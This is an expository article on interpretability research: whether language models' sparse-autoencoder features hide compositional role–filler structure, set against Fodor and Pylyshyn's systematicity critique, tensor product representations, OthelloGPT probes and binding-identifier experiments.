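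Even this is an underestimate, because it assumes that each name and verb occurs only once. One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples is that John hates Mary and Sally, and Bill loves Mary. This activates the same six features, because a feature is either active or not, however many clauses need it. Two subjects, two verbs and two objects allow eight possible clauses, and there are 256 ways to choose which of the eight are true. Of these, 193 use all six features, so they all activate the same set.

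If every feature from the first clause had strength 1 and every feature from the second had strength 0.1, a reader could use the strengths to sort the features into clauses. Some small recurrent networks similarly use size to record the order of a sequence. But the sorting would then depend on the strengths, so the roles built into the features would not be enough.

### Finer features and the explosion of primitives

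The obvious fix is to make the features more specific by adding the verb, which gives features such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved". Each of the four situations in the list then has a different set of active features. This requires 2 × 10,000 × 1,000, or 20 million features, which would have seemed absurd in 1988 but is less than the 34 million in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

This repair works only when the verbs differ. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" both activate John as lover, Bill as lover, Mary as loved and Sally as loved. In general, the features active for k clauses with the same verb are compatible with k! readings.

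Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore consider features that also include the other participant, such as being the agent who loves Mary. A feature that attributes this property to John contains a noun, a verb and another noun, so each clause needs its own feature and the total number of features is back at 10¹¹.

| Example of a feature | Features needed | What the features fail to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
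| John | 11,000 | "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| John as subject | 21,000 | "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" |
| John as lover | 20 million | "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" |
| John as lover of Mary | 100 billion | "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" |

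A dictionary of 100 billion features would be about 3,000 times as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. It would be hard to train even with unlimited computing power, because an autoencoder can learn a feature only from examples. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion training vectors, which would be only one for every twelve features in a dictionary this size. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to include, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

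The figure of 100 billion covers only the simplest clauses. If each noun can also have one of 1,000 adjectives, the number rises to 10¹⁷. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. They call the result a "grotesque explosion of primitives", and note that natural languages need only about as many words as an ordinary dictionary contains.

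The last row of the table comes from one of their footnotes. Let P be "John loves Mary" and Q be "Bill hates Sally", each with its own feature. Both "P because Q" and "Q because P" activate {P, because, Q}, although they swap cause and effect. One could add roles again, with features for "P as cause" and "P as effect". That doubles the number of clause features, and the same problem returns one level up when a text contains two explanations, because nothing in the set indicates which cause goes with which effect.

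Building the features from parts would stop the explosion. A feature such as ((John agent) loves (Mary object)) would not need its own vocabulary entry if the system could assemble it from "John", "loves", "Mary" and the roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the parts of such a feature would stand in the same relations as the constituents of a Classical symbol, but the proposal was meant to do without those relations.

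### Two unrelated Johns

The other problem arises even with a single clause. If features are atoms, "John as subject" is no more related to "John as object" than to "has a handle", because the shared word "John" is only in the labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the scheme leaves systematicity unexplained, since a system's having the first feature is no reason to expect it to have the second. Yet children's language seems to be systematic from the start. They cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects.

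A defender can answer that a model will learn features for both John as subject and John as object, because John appears in both roles in any large body of text. This explains why the two abilities usually occur together, but it makes the connection depend on what the training data happens to contain. It also predicts that a name seen only as a subject would have no feature as an object, and that an invented name would have neither feature. Yet language models commonly write about a character in both roles after a user makes up her name.

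As atoms, "John as subject" and "Mary as subject" have nothing in common either, so a process that applies to subjects in general would have to connect separately to 10,000 features. Fodor and Pylyshyn's Connectionist machine has the same problem, because it needs a new path for each new conjunction.

All of this depends on the features being unrelated. Features with separate dictionary entries can still have related directions in the model's vector space. If every "as subject" direction differed from the matching "as object" direction in the same way, the model could use that regularity, and role-specific features would be the visible result of a more general scheme.

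### Short sentences and separate positions

One reply to the two-clause problem, in the spirit of Rumelhart and McClelland's objection to the productivity argument, is that real sentences are short, so a practical scheme need not handle unlimited combinations. Limiting sentence length does avoid an astronomical number of combinations, but it leaves the ambiguity that made finer features necessary. That ambiguity arises even with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally," which has only seven words and is easy to understand.

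General knowledge helps more. "The dog chased the cat and the waiter spilled the soup" also has four readings as a set of features, but in two of them someone chases the soup and someone else spills the cat. A model that has learned what can be spilled could reject those two, and it could rank the correct reading above the one in which the waiter chases the cat and the dog spills the soup. This method fails when several readings are plausible, as in "Alice paid Bob and Carol sued Dan", which is when a reader most needs the features to show who did what.

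A better reply is that one set of features rarely has to describe a whole sentence. A transformer has a separate vector at each token, so it could represent the first clause at "Mary" and the second at "Sally". Each set of active features would then describe one clause, and 21,000 features would be enough to describe it without ambiguity. This removes the collision wherever the model represents the clauses at different tokens.

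The model doesn't always keep the clauses apart. In Pythia-70M, the feature for a plural main subject appears at every token of the embedded clause, which is why it interferes with the verb after "The boys that the mother". Even when the model keeps the clauses apart, it must still relate them. To represent that John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally, it has to connect what it holds at one position with what it holds at another, in the right direction. No list of features at a single position can show that connection unless the vocabulary has a feature for it.

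## The case that the feature list conceals role–filler structure

If a model builds the directions for "John as subject" and "John as object" from a single vector for John, the objection that the two Johns are unrelated applies to the feature list, not to the model.

### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, introduced a scheme of this kind in 1987 and set it out at length in 1990. In a tensor product representation (TPR), each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's. This operation, the outer product (written ⊗), gives a table with one row for each number in the filler's vector and one column for each number in the role's. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

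Suppose John = (1, 2), Mary = (2, −1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore a third dimension. A semicolon marks a new row.

| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the subject | John ⊗ subject = [1 0; 2 0] | Mary ⊗ subject = [2 0; −1 0] |
| Bind the object | Mary ⊗ object = [2 2; −1 −1] | John ⊗ object = [1 1; 2 2] |
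| Add | [3 2; 1 −1] | [3 1; 1 2] |
| Unbind the subject | (3 − 2, 1 + 1) = (1, 2), John | (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1), Mary |
| Unbind the object | (2, −1), Mary | (1, 2), John |

To unbind a role, one multiplies the table by a vector whose inner product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For the subject this vector is (1, −1), which subtracts the second column from the first. For the object it is (0, 1), which picks out the second column.

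The first column is (3, 1) for both sentences because both role vectors begin with 1, which makes that column the unordered sum John + Mary. The second column contains the vector for whoever is the object. Whether John counts as a part of the sum in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense is a separate dispute.

Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If there are too many roles for that, the recovered fillers contain some interference but may still be close enough to identify.

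The residual stream holds vectors, not tables. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore write the table out as one long vector T, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

h = WT + b

W can stretch and rotate the space, so the numbers in h need not show any visible pattern. And because W acts on each term of a sum separately, the vector for "John loves Mary" is

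h = b + W(John ⊗ subject) + W(Mary ⊗ object)

This has the form of the sparse autoencoder's equation. W(John ⊗ subject) is the same vector in every sentence with John as its subject, so an autoencoder could perfectly reconstruct the representations of such sentences with one feature for each filler–role pair. The active features would be {John as subject, Mary as object}, and the list would not show that each feature's vector came from multiplying a filler by a role.

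### One concept, several features

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler scheme, additive matrix binding, that leads to the same place. To represent an ordered pair of vectors x and y, one fixes two different matrices A and B and computes

r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now changes r. The simplest version transforms only y, so that r = x + Ay. Let x be the animal on top and y the animal underneath. If a duck is (1, 0, 0, 0), a capybara is (0, 1, 0, 0), and A swaps the first two numbers with the last two, then a duck on a capybara is (1, 0, 0, 1) and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0), whereas plain addition gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for both.

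An autoencoder that trained on many such scenes would find four directions, although there are only two animals. For the general case, let x and y each be a sparse sum of the same m feature directions, with every feature present independently with probability 1/m:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ

x + Ay = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

If A is a random rotation of a high-dimensional space, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly perpendicular to the vectors vᵢ. The result is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular directions that switch on and off independently, as 2m unrelated features would, so a capable dictionary-learning method will find all of v₁, …, vₘ and Av₁, …, Avₘ. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features. Each vᵢ and its echo Avᵢ stand for the same concept in two different places. A list of three items gives three versions of every concept.

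A tensor product representation also appears in a dictionary as echo features. For a fixed role, W(filler ⊗ role) is linear in the filler, so it equals the filler's vector multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the role. One matrix maps each noun's vector to its subject feature, and another maps it to its object feature. When the roles are linearly independent, role-specific matrices and tensor products can produce exactly the same codes.

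A transformer's attention heads could do this. Each head takes information from one position, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the vector at another position, much as the formula adds Ay to x. Wattenberg and Viégas call the parallel suggestive but inexact, partly because a single head's matrix keeps only a few dimensions and need not resemble a rotation.

They also describe a practical problem. If a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's own vector, a feature for toxic content acquires an echo that means "the previous token was toxic". A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, could learn this echo and predict toxicity well. But subtracting the echo might do little to make the model's text less toxic, since the next word may depend more on the current token than on the previous one.

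### From m features to m²

Echoes multiply the size of the dictionary by the number of roles, which is tolerable when the roles are just subject and object. The growth is much worse if any feature can bind to any other. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a model that takes the outer product of x and y and compresses it to the original number of dimensions with a linear map π:

r = π(x ⊗ y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ)

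Every pair (i, j) now has its own direction, so m features can become m². A model with 1,000 basic features could fill a dictionary with a million product features. If three features are active in x and four in y, twelve product features are active in r, and the list does not show that seven items would describe the same state.

The separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry could be such products, with "preposition" as one factor and a topic as the other. Wattenberg and Viégas see some hope in this, because a method that factored such features automatically would replace a huge list of products with a much shorter list of factors. Their derivations show what a dictionary would contain if a model bound its features in these ways, but not whether any model does.

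### Digits and occupations

Zhang and McCoy tested whether the vectors of trained networks have the form WT + b. For each network, they trained a Tensor Product Encoder. The encoder takes an input's filler–role pairs, such as "2 in first place" and "1 in second place", and computes WT + b from them. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the output is close to the vector the frozen network produces for the same input.

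They began with recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six items. For each task, they generated 50,000 random sequences from a vocabulary of 20 numbers and trained three kinds of network. After fitting the encoders, they replaced each network's summary of a sequence with the encoder's version, and the network produced its output from that. On average, the whole output was correct 99.97% of the time. The encoders captured 94% of the variance in the summaries on average, but only 83% for the simplest network on the reversing task. That network still made no errors, so the missing variance was not needed to reverse the sequences correctly.

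The other test used 29,645 sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", built from 77 occupations that can be subject or object and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). For each sentence, the encoder received three role–filler pairs, one each for the subject, verb and object. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the sentence vectors of three embedding models and to the last-layer vectors of three language models at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence is available. On sentences outside the training set, it captured 94% of the variance for ModernBERT, 92% for EmbeddingGemma and 90% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It captured less for the language models, with 74% for GPT-OSS-20B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 64% for OLMo-2-13B.

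Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because no one trained them to summarise a sentence at its full stop. The lower scores also indicate that the words interact. These sentences differ in only three words, so those words fully determine the vector, and the encoder adds up one contribution from each. Apart from imperfect training, the missing 26% to 36% must come from interactions, such as an effect of "teach" together with "chef" that neither word has alone.

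Some of this remainder may be closer to noise than to content. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences of varying structure, word for word, from the full-stop vectors of language models. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors but 96% from tensor product approximations of them, even though it was trained only on the real ones. They infer that the model implements the tensor product format imperfectly and that the approximation removes the imperfections. But the decoder only had to recover the words in order, so the part that the approximation discards could still matter for something else.

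### An autoencoder derived from the parts

A fitted Tensor Product Encoder allows Zhang and McCoy to calculate a sparse autoencoder instead of training one. To get the feature for "actor as subject", one starts from a vector h and takes three steps:

1. Subtract b and apply an approximate inverse of W, which recovers the table T.
2. Multiply T by the unbinding vector for the subject, u, which gives the vector of whatever fills that role.
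3. Take the inner product of that vector with f, the filler vector for "actor".

In the worked example with John and Mary, the score for "John as subject" is (1, 2) · (1, 2) = 5 when John is the subject and (1, 2) · (2, −1) = 0 when Mary is. All three steps are linear, so they collapse into one weighted sum and one constant. With W⁺ for the approximate inverse,

score = w · h − w · b, where w = (W⁺)ᵀ(f ⊗ u)

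A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes exactly this, then sets negative results to zero. One feature for each pair gives 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features.

Zhang and McCoy compared this constructed autoencoder with the two kinds they had trained. The ordinary ones had 1,024 to 4,096 features, and the ones trained with pairs as targets had the same 159 features as the constructed version. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed. The second is the score for how reliably its features track their pairs, where chance is 50%.

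| Model | Ordinary training | Trained with pairs as targets | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0 / 72.5 | 96.8 / 100.0 | 92.9 / 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9 / 92.6 | 98.7 / 97.3 | 96.8 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9 / 80.8 | 96.5 / 99.4 | 91.6 / 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 / 94.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98.4 / 94.0 | 98.9 / 99.9 | 98.2 / 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.1 / 99.5 | 98.5 / 99.9 |

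The constructed dictionary rebuilds the vectors nearly as well as the trained dictionaries do, and its features track their pairs about as well as features trained directly on the pairs. So a dictionary that looks like a flat list of 159 items can come from 82 word vectors and three role vectors. The reduction is modest here only because the template has so few roles.

The table is weaker evidence about the language models themselves. The constructed autoencoder rebuilds 98% to 99% of the variance in their vectors, although the encoder it was built from captured only 64% to 74%. The encoder has to predict a vector from three words, each either present or absent, whereas the autoencoder takes the vector itself as input and can give every feature any positive strength. Its high score therefore shows that the 159 directions together cover these vectors well, but not that three active features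 would be enough to rebuild one.

### Shared parts or a lookup table

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects behaviour. A language model should continue "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "linguist", or with "actor" if "actor" replaces "linguist" in the first sentence. In a standard patching experiment, a researcher copies the vector at one layer and position from one prompt into the other and measures how far the answer shifts. Zhang and McCoy repeated this with vectors calculated from a single prompt, using the difference W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject). Across all layers and positions, the effects of the calculated and copied vectors correlated at 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B.

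This is strong evidence that the calculated difference matches the one the models use. But we would expect the same result if "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" were atoms with no shared part, since replacing one atom with the other would make the same change.

The good fits have the same weakness. For the embedding models, the encoder had 128 numbers for each of 82 words and four for each of three roles, so all the word vectors can be linearly independent, and so can all their products with the roles. W can then send each product to any vector, so it can act as a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can arrive at such degenerate solutions. A good fit on familiar pairs therefore shows that a vector is a sum of one contribution per pair, but not that the contributions of "John as subject" and "John as object" have anything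 in common.

Withholding some pairs from the encoder's training avoids this problem. If the encoder was trained on "professor" only as an object, it must construct the subject version from "professor" as an object and other nouns as subjects. It can succeed only if the network's own directions follow a consistent pattern across nouns and roles.

Zhang and McCoy withheld one number at each of the six positions, for example 2 in first place and 7 in second. On sequences with at least one withheld pair, substituting the encoder's vector gave a fully correct output 94% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for the simplest networks and lowest, at 82%, for a more complex network on the copying task. For sentences, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The encoder captured 97% of the variance on familiar pairs and 95% on sentences with new ones. They ran the sentence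 test only on the three embedding models.

McCoy and colleagues extended the test to language models and set a strict baseline. If a sentence contains n withheld pairs and the representation has no shared parts, the best strategy is to place the familiar words and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds with probability 1/n! (one in six for three pairs). Their approximations beat this baseline at the full stop in all seven language models, and in GPT-OSS-20B on five of six tasks in logic, code, arithmetic and grammar, with arithmetic the exception. They also ran the method on artificial codes of known structure, where it generalised only if the code had shared parts. These results are the best evidence so far that role-specific directions in real models are products of common factors.

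This evidence doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the encoder, not from the networks' own training. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often do badly when pairs are withheld from their training. In an experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. A network might therefore develop related vectors for the combinations in its training data but no suitable vectors for others. Shared parts of this kind show regularity in what a network has learned, but they don't guarantee that it can represent new combinations, as systematicity requires.

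### Parallelograms and why roles should not form them

If features share parts, this should be visible in the geometry of an ordinary dictionary. The familiar pattern is the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", in which the difference between "man" and "woman" equals the difference between "king" and "queen". Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such shapes in the model Gemma-2-2b by computing the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouping similar differences.

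Li and colleagues first searched for parallelograms among the directions of sparse features and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for pairs of related words in an early layer, where many features correspond to single tokens. Good parallelograms were rare there too. One cause was word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which shifted its vector in a direction unrelated to countries or capitals. After they removed such distractors, the country–capital differences lined up much better.

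The clean shapes are therefore in the model's activations, not among the sparse features. The removal method also helped produce them. Li and colleagues used a projection that reduces variation within each known relation, such as country to capital, relative to variation between relations. This makes the differences between paired items in the same relation more alike.

In any case, a perfect parallelogram would be the wrong thing to find for grammatical roles. Suppose that moving from object to subject changed every noun's direction by the same amount:

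(John as subject) − (John as object) = (Mary as subject) − (Mary as object)

Rearranging gives

(John as subject) + (Mary as object) = (Mary as subject) + (John as object)

The left side is the code for "John loves Mary" and the right side is the code for "Mary loves John", so the two sentences would again be indistinguishable. This happens whenever a role-specific feature is just the word's vector plus a role vector. Multiplication avoids the collision because the difference between a word's subject and object features then depends on the word. For John, the difference is John ⊗ (subject − object), which is [0 −1; 0 −2] in the worked example. For Mary, it is [0 −2; 0 1].

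Tensor products predict parallelograms between sentence vectors when one filler changes and its role stays the same. Changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" should shift the sentence vector by W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object are. Zhang and McCoy found that in ModernBERT, such shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the shifts the encoder predicted, where 1 means the same direction.

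The sign of hidden role–filler structure in a dictionary would be a single matrix that turns many subject features into the matching object features. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed looking for such a matrix as a test for echo features. A search for equal differences between subject and object features would miss it, because the matrix moves each feature by a different amount. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and McCoy looked for one in an ordinary dictionary, so the most direct test of this account on learned features has not yet been done.

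### Factoring the squares of a board

The closest work to this test uses OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the move lists of 20 million games, without any description of the board. Earlier researchers found that they could read the whole board from its activations with linear probes. Each of the 64 squares has one direction for being empty, one for holding a piece of the player to move, and one for holding a piece of the opponent. A flat list of these 192 directions doesn't show that "D3 empty" and "D3 opponent" concern the same square.

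Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with shared parts. It has one vector for each square (the role), one for each state of a square (the filler) and a linear map from the model's activations to a binding table. The score for a square and a state is the square's vector times the table times the state's vector. With 52 numbers in each square's vector and two in each state's, the probe matched the 99% accuracy of the 192 separate directions with 58% of their parameters. Multiplying the probe's parts together gave directions close to those of the independently trained linear probes.

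Any set of directions can be compressed to some extent, so they compared their probe with a general-purpose method that reduces the 192 directions without using the division into squares and states. With the same number of parameters, that method reached 85%. The comparison slightly favors the structured probe, which reads 52 × 2 = 104 numbers from the model, while the general-purpose method reads only 80. When it reads 120, it reaches 99%. The structured probe still has some advantage, but less than the two accuracies suggest.

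The geometry of the square vectors is more persuasive. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours in the learned space are adjacent to it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. It explains 24% for a control probe trained on random codes for the same boards, and 3% for one trained on boards with randomly assigned pieces. So OthelloGPT's directions contain information about how squares relate, which a list of 192 labels leaves out.

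Lee and colleagues could also change a square's state inside the model by swapping one outer product, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, with almost no errors. Edits with the ordinary linear directions worked as well, so this experiment does not favour the structured account. They explicitly do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or uses separate vectors for squares and pieces.

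### Roles supplied by the researcher

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the roles. Zhang and McCoy specified which word was the subject, and Lee and colleagues specified the 64 squares. Zhang and McCoy did this to study how models encode information without also having to discover what the models encode. But it leaves open which roles, if any, a model uses by itself. In a fixed template the subject is always the second word, so results from such sentences cannot show whether the model represents a grammatical role or a position.

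McCoy and colleagues separated the two by varying the syntax. Roles that counted words from both ends of the sentence fitted the full-stop vectors of all seven language models much better than grammatical roles did. But when GPT-OSS-20B was carrying out a task, such as putting a sentence into the passive, roles specific to the task fitted best. In a follow-up on two of the grammar tasks, edits usually worked if they respected the structure of the sentence and usually failed if they respected only word order. The same model may therefore use different roles at different positions and for different purposes.

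A good fit can also make a network appear to have more structure than it has. An approximation that counts from both ends will fit a network that counts only from the left, because it includes the count from the left. And since all the major schemes for binding in vectors are special cases of WT + b, a good fit does not show which one the network uses.

Shared parts also don't solve the two-clause problem. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the tables for the two subjects add up to (John + Bill) ⊗ subject, and unbinding the subject returns John + Bill, so the four readings remain. The remedy is either finer roles, such as "subject of the first clause", or a scheme that lets a whole bound structure fill a role in a larger one. Smolensky's mathematics allows such nesting, but these experiments used only single items as fillers, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences had only one clause.

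The most direct evidence that a language model uses roles comes from edits that change a word's role but keep the word. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the contribution of "polite" as a modifier of the object and added its contribution as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS-20B then put the sentence into the present tense as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The edit worked in 98% of cases for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases.

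To do this, they had to edit the vectors of many tokens, since their analysis predicts that each token's vector also contains bindings for the words before it. When they edited only the tokens of the words in question, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role succeeded much less often. A word's identity is mostly at its own position, but its role is spread over the vectors of several tokens, so the active set at any one token can contain only part of the role.

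## The case that binding is done across token positions

If roles are spread over several tokens, a model's syntax may consist of relations between the token vectors that attention compares. If so, a researcher who applies a dictionary to one position at a time would miss it.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how a relation might be visible only in a pair of token vectors, tᵢ and tⱼ. In a simple version, the relation holds when

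tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

where the matrix A and the vector b depend only on the relation. If A and b stand for "is the capital of", for example, they turn the vector for France into something close to the vector for Paris. Wattenberg and Viégas also point to evidence that distances between token vectors in BERT, an early transformer, follow a sentence's parse tree.

Fixed values of A and b work for facts that a model learned in training. They can't represent that Alice lives in France, which may be true in one text and false in the next. The model has to encode that connection in its activations as it processes the text.

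### A shared identifier

Suppose a text places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. The model could add one vector, i₁, at the tokens for the first pair and another, i₂, at the tokens for the second.

| Token | Vector at that token |
|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + i₁ |
| France | France + i₁ |
| Bob | Bob + i₂ |
| Thailand | Thailand + i₂ |

When asked where Bob lives, the model finds the earlier "Bob", retrieves its i₂, and looks for a country that also has i₂. i₂ works as a pointer, meaning that it stores where to find an item instead of the item itself.

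Attention suits this kind of search. An attention head multiplies the vector at the searching position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector at each earlier position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to e^score. Suppose both matrices map i₁ to (1, 0) and i₂ to (0, 1), and the score is ten times the dot product. The query for Bob's country is (0, 1), so France scores 0 and Thailand scores 10, which gives Thailand 99.995% of the weight between the two.

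The result would be the same with i₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and i₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), because the dot products are still 0 and 1. The identifiers have to match within a pair and differ between pairs, but their exact values don't matter.

Identifiers also resolve the two-clause problem. In "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", i₁ marks the words of the first clause and i₂ those of the second, so only one of the four readings remains. The model adds identifiers to contents, so it doesn't need a feature for each combination. With 21,000 role-specific features and ten identifiers, it needs 21,010 vectors instead of 210,000.

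Addition would fail if both people were in one vector:

(John + i₁) + (Bill + i₂) = (John + i₂) + (Bill + i₁)

This collision rules out perfect parallelograms for grammatical roles, but it doesn't arise across token positions because the model keeps John's vector and Bill's vector separate.

### How researchers found the identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt gave the first direct evidence in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They worked mainly with LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, and with texts like the one about Alice and Bob. They replaced the activations at the first country in one text with those from the first country in another, and held the rest of the context's activations fixed. The model then assigned the new country to the first person and still answered correctly about the second. The new activations came from a text about different people, so they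 couldn't have contained the first person's name. Something common to first countries in both texts must have linked the new country to the first person.

That might have been the country's place in the word order. To check, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's positional codes so that the two countries, or the two names, gradually moved past each other, and the answers barely changed.

They then tested whether identifiers are vectors that the model adds. They estimated the difference between the two country identifiers by subtracting the average activation at countries mentioned first from the average at countries mentioned second, and did the same for names. These differences let them swap the identifiers while leaving the names and countries in place. The table gives the accuracy of the original answers, corrected for the model's bias towards some answers.

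| Identifiers exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' only | 0% | 3% |
| Names' only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The last row is the most informative. After a double exchange, every name and country has the wrong identifier, but the pairs match again and the model again answers correctly. Its answers therefore depend on whether the identifiers within a pair match, not on which identifier the pair has.

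Feng and Steinhardt also found that sums and differences of identifiers often worked as new identifiers. When two identifiers were too close together, the model confused the pairs and accuracy fell towards 50%. Identifiers from one task could also work in another. In texts with three names and three countries, where guessing gives 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own identifiers, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with those from a task with short biographies. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, although models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

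In 2024 Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built on this with propositional probes. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as finding a binding subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream that contains the binding information. Chalmers proposed combining sparse autoencoders with binding probes that pair a name with a country when the two match within this subspace.

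### Following a pointer through the layers

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced in more detail how a model gets from question to answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and others used a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

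A lookback is a recurring pattern in which the model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens, one earlier and one later. The earlier copy serves as an address and sits beside a payload, the information that the model may need later. Attention matches the later copy, which serves as a pointer, with the address and brings the payload forward.

The references in these stories are ordering identifiers, which mark a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. The model gathers the identifiers of each drink's character and container at the drink's token. When a question mentions a character and a container, the model uses their identifiers as a pointer to the right drink token and retrieves that drink's own ordering identifier. It then uses this identifier as a pointer in a second lookback, which retrieves the drink itself.

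One experiment distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. In the original story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. Another story introduces the characters and containers in reverse order with new drinks, so the right answer, tea, is the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the second story's run into the original's. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories, so the vector must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

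Prakash and colleagues also tested sentences stating that one character can see what the other does. They copied vectors from a story in which the characters could see each other into one in which they couldn't. Copying only the visibility sentence's vectors changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer vectors changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, copying either set alone was not enough, but copying both changed the answer. This would be expected if the model were matching a pointer with an address, since changing only one of them destroys the match.

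### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Two characters are easy to tell apart by order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item.

- The positional mechanism works out which group in the list the question is about and retrieves the answer from that place.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the queried word.
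- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model has obtained in an earlier step.

The reflexive mechanism is indirect because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't include information about tea, though the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim. So to answer who loves tea, the model can't search for a name marked with "tea" and must first get a pointer to "Tim" from the later word.

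All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of texts in which the mechanisms conflict. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second text into the first, just before retrieval begins.

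| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | No effect | tea |

"Pie" is also the right answer to the second text's question, so the copied vector might have contained the answer itself. To rule this out, they changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The vector at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer to "cod", which failed because the word was not in the original text to be retrieved.

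Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on ten tasks. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the start and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers, and many of its other answers came from groups close to the right position. The lexical mechanism dominated there when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first.

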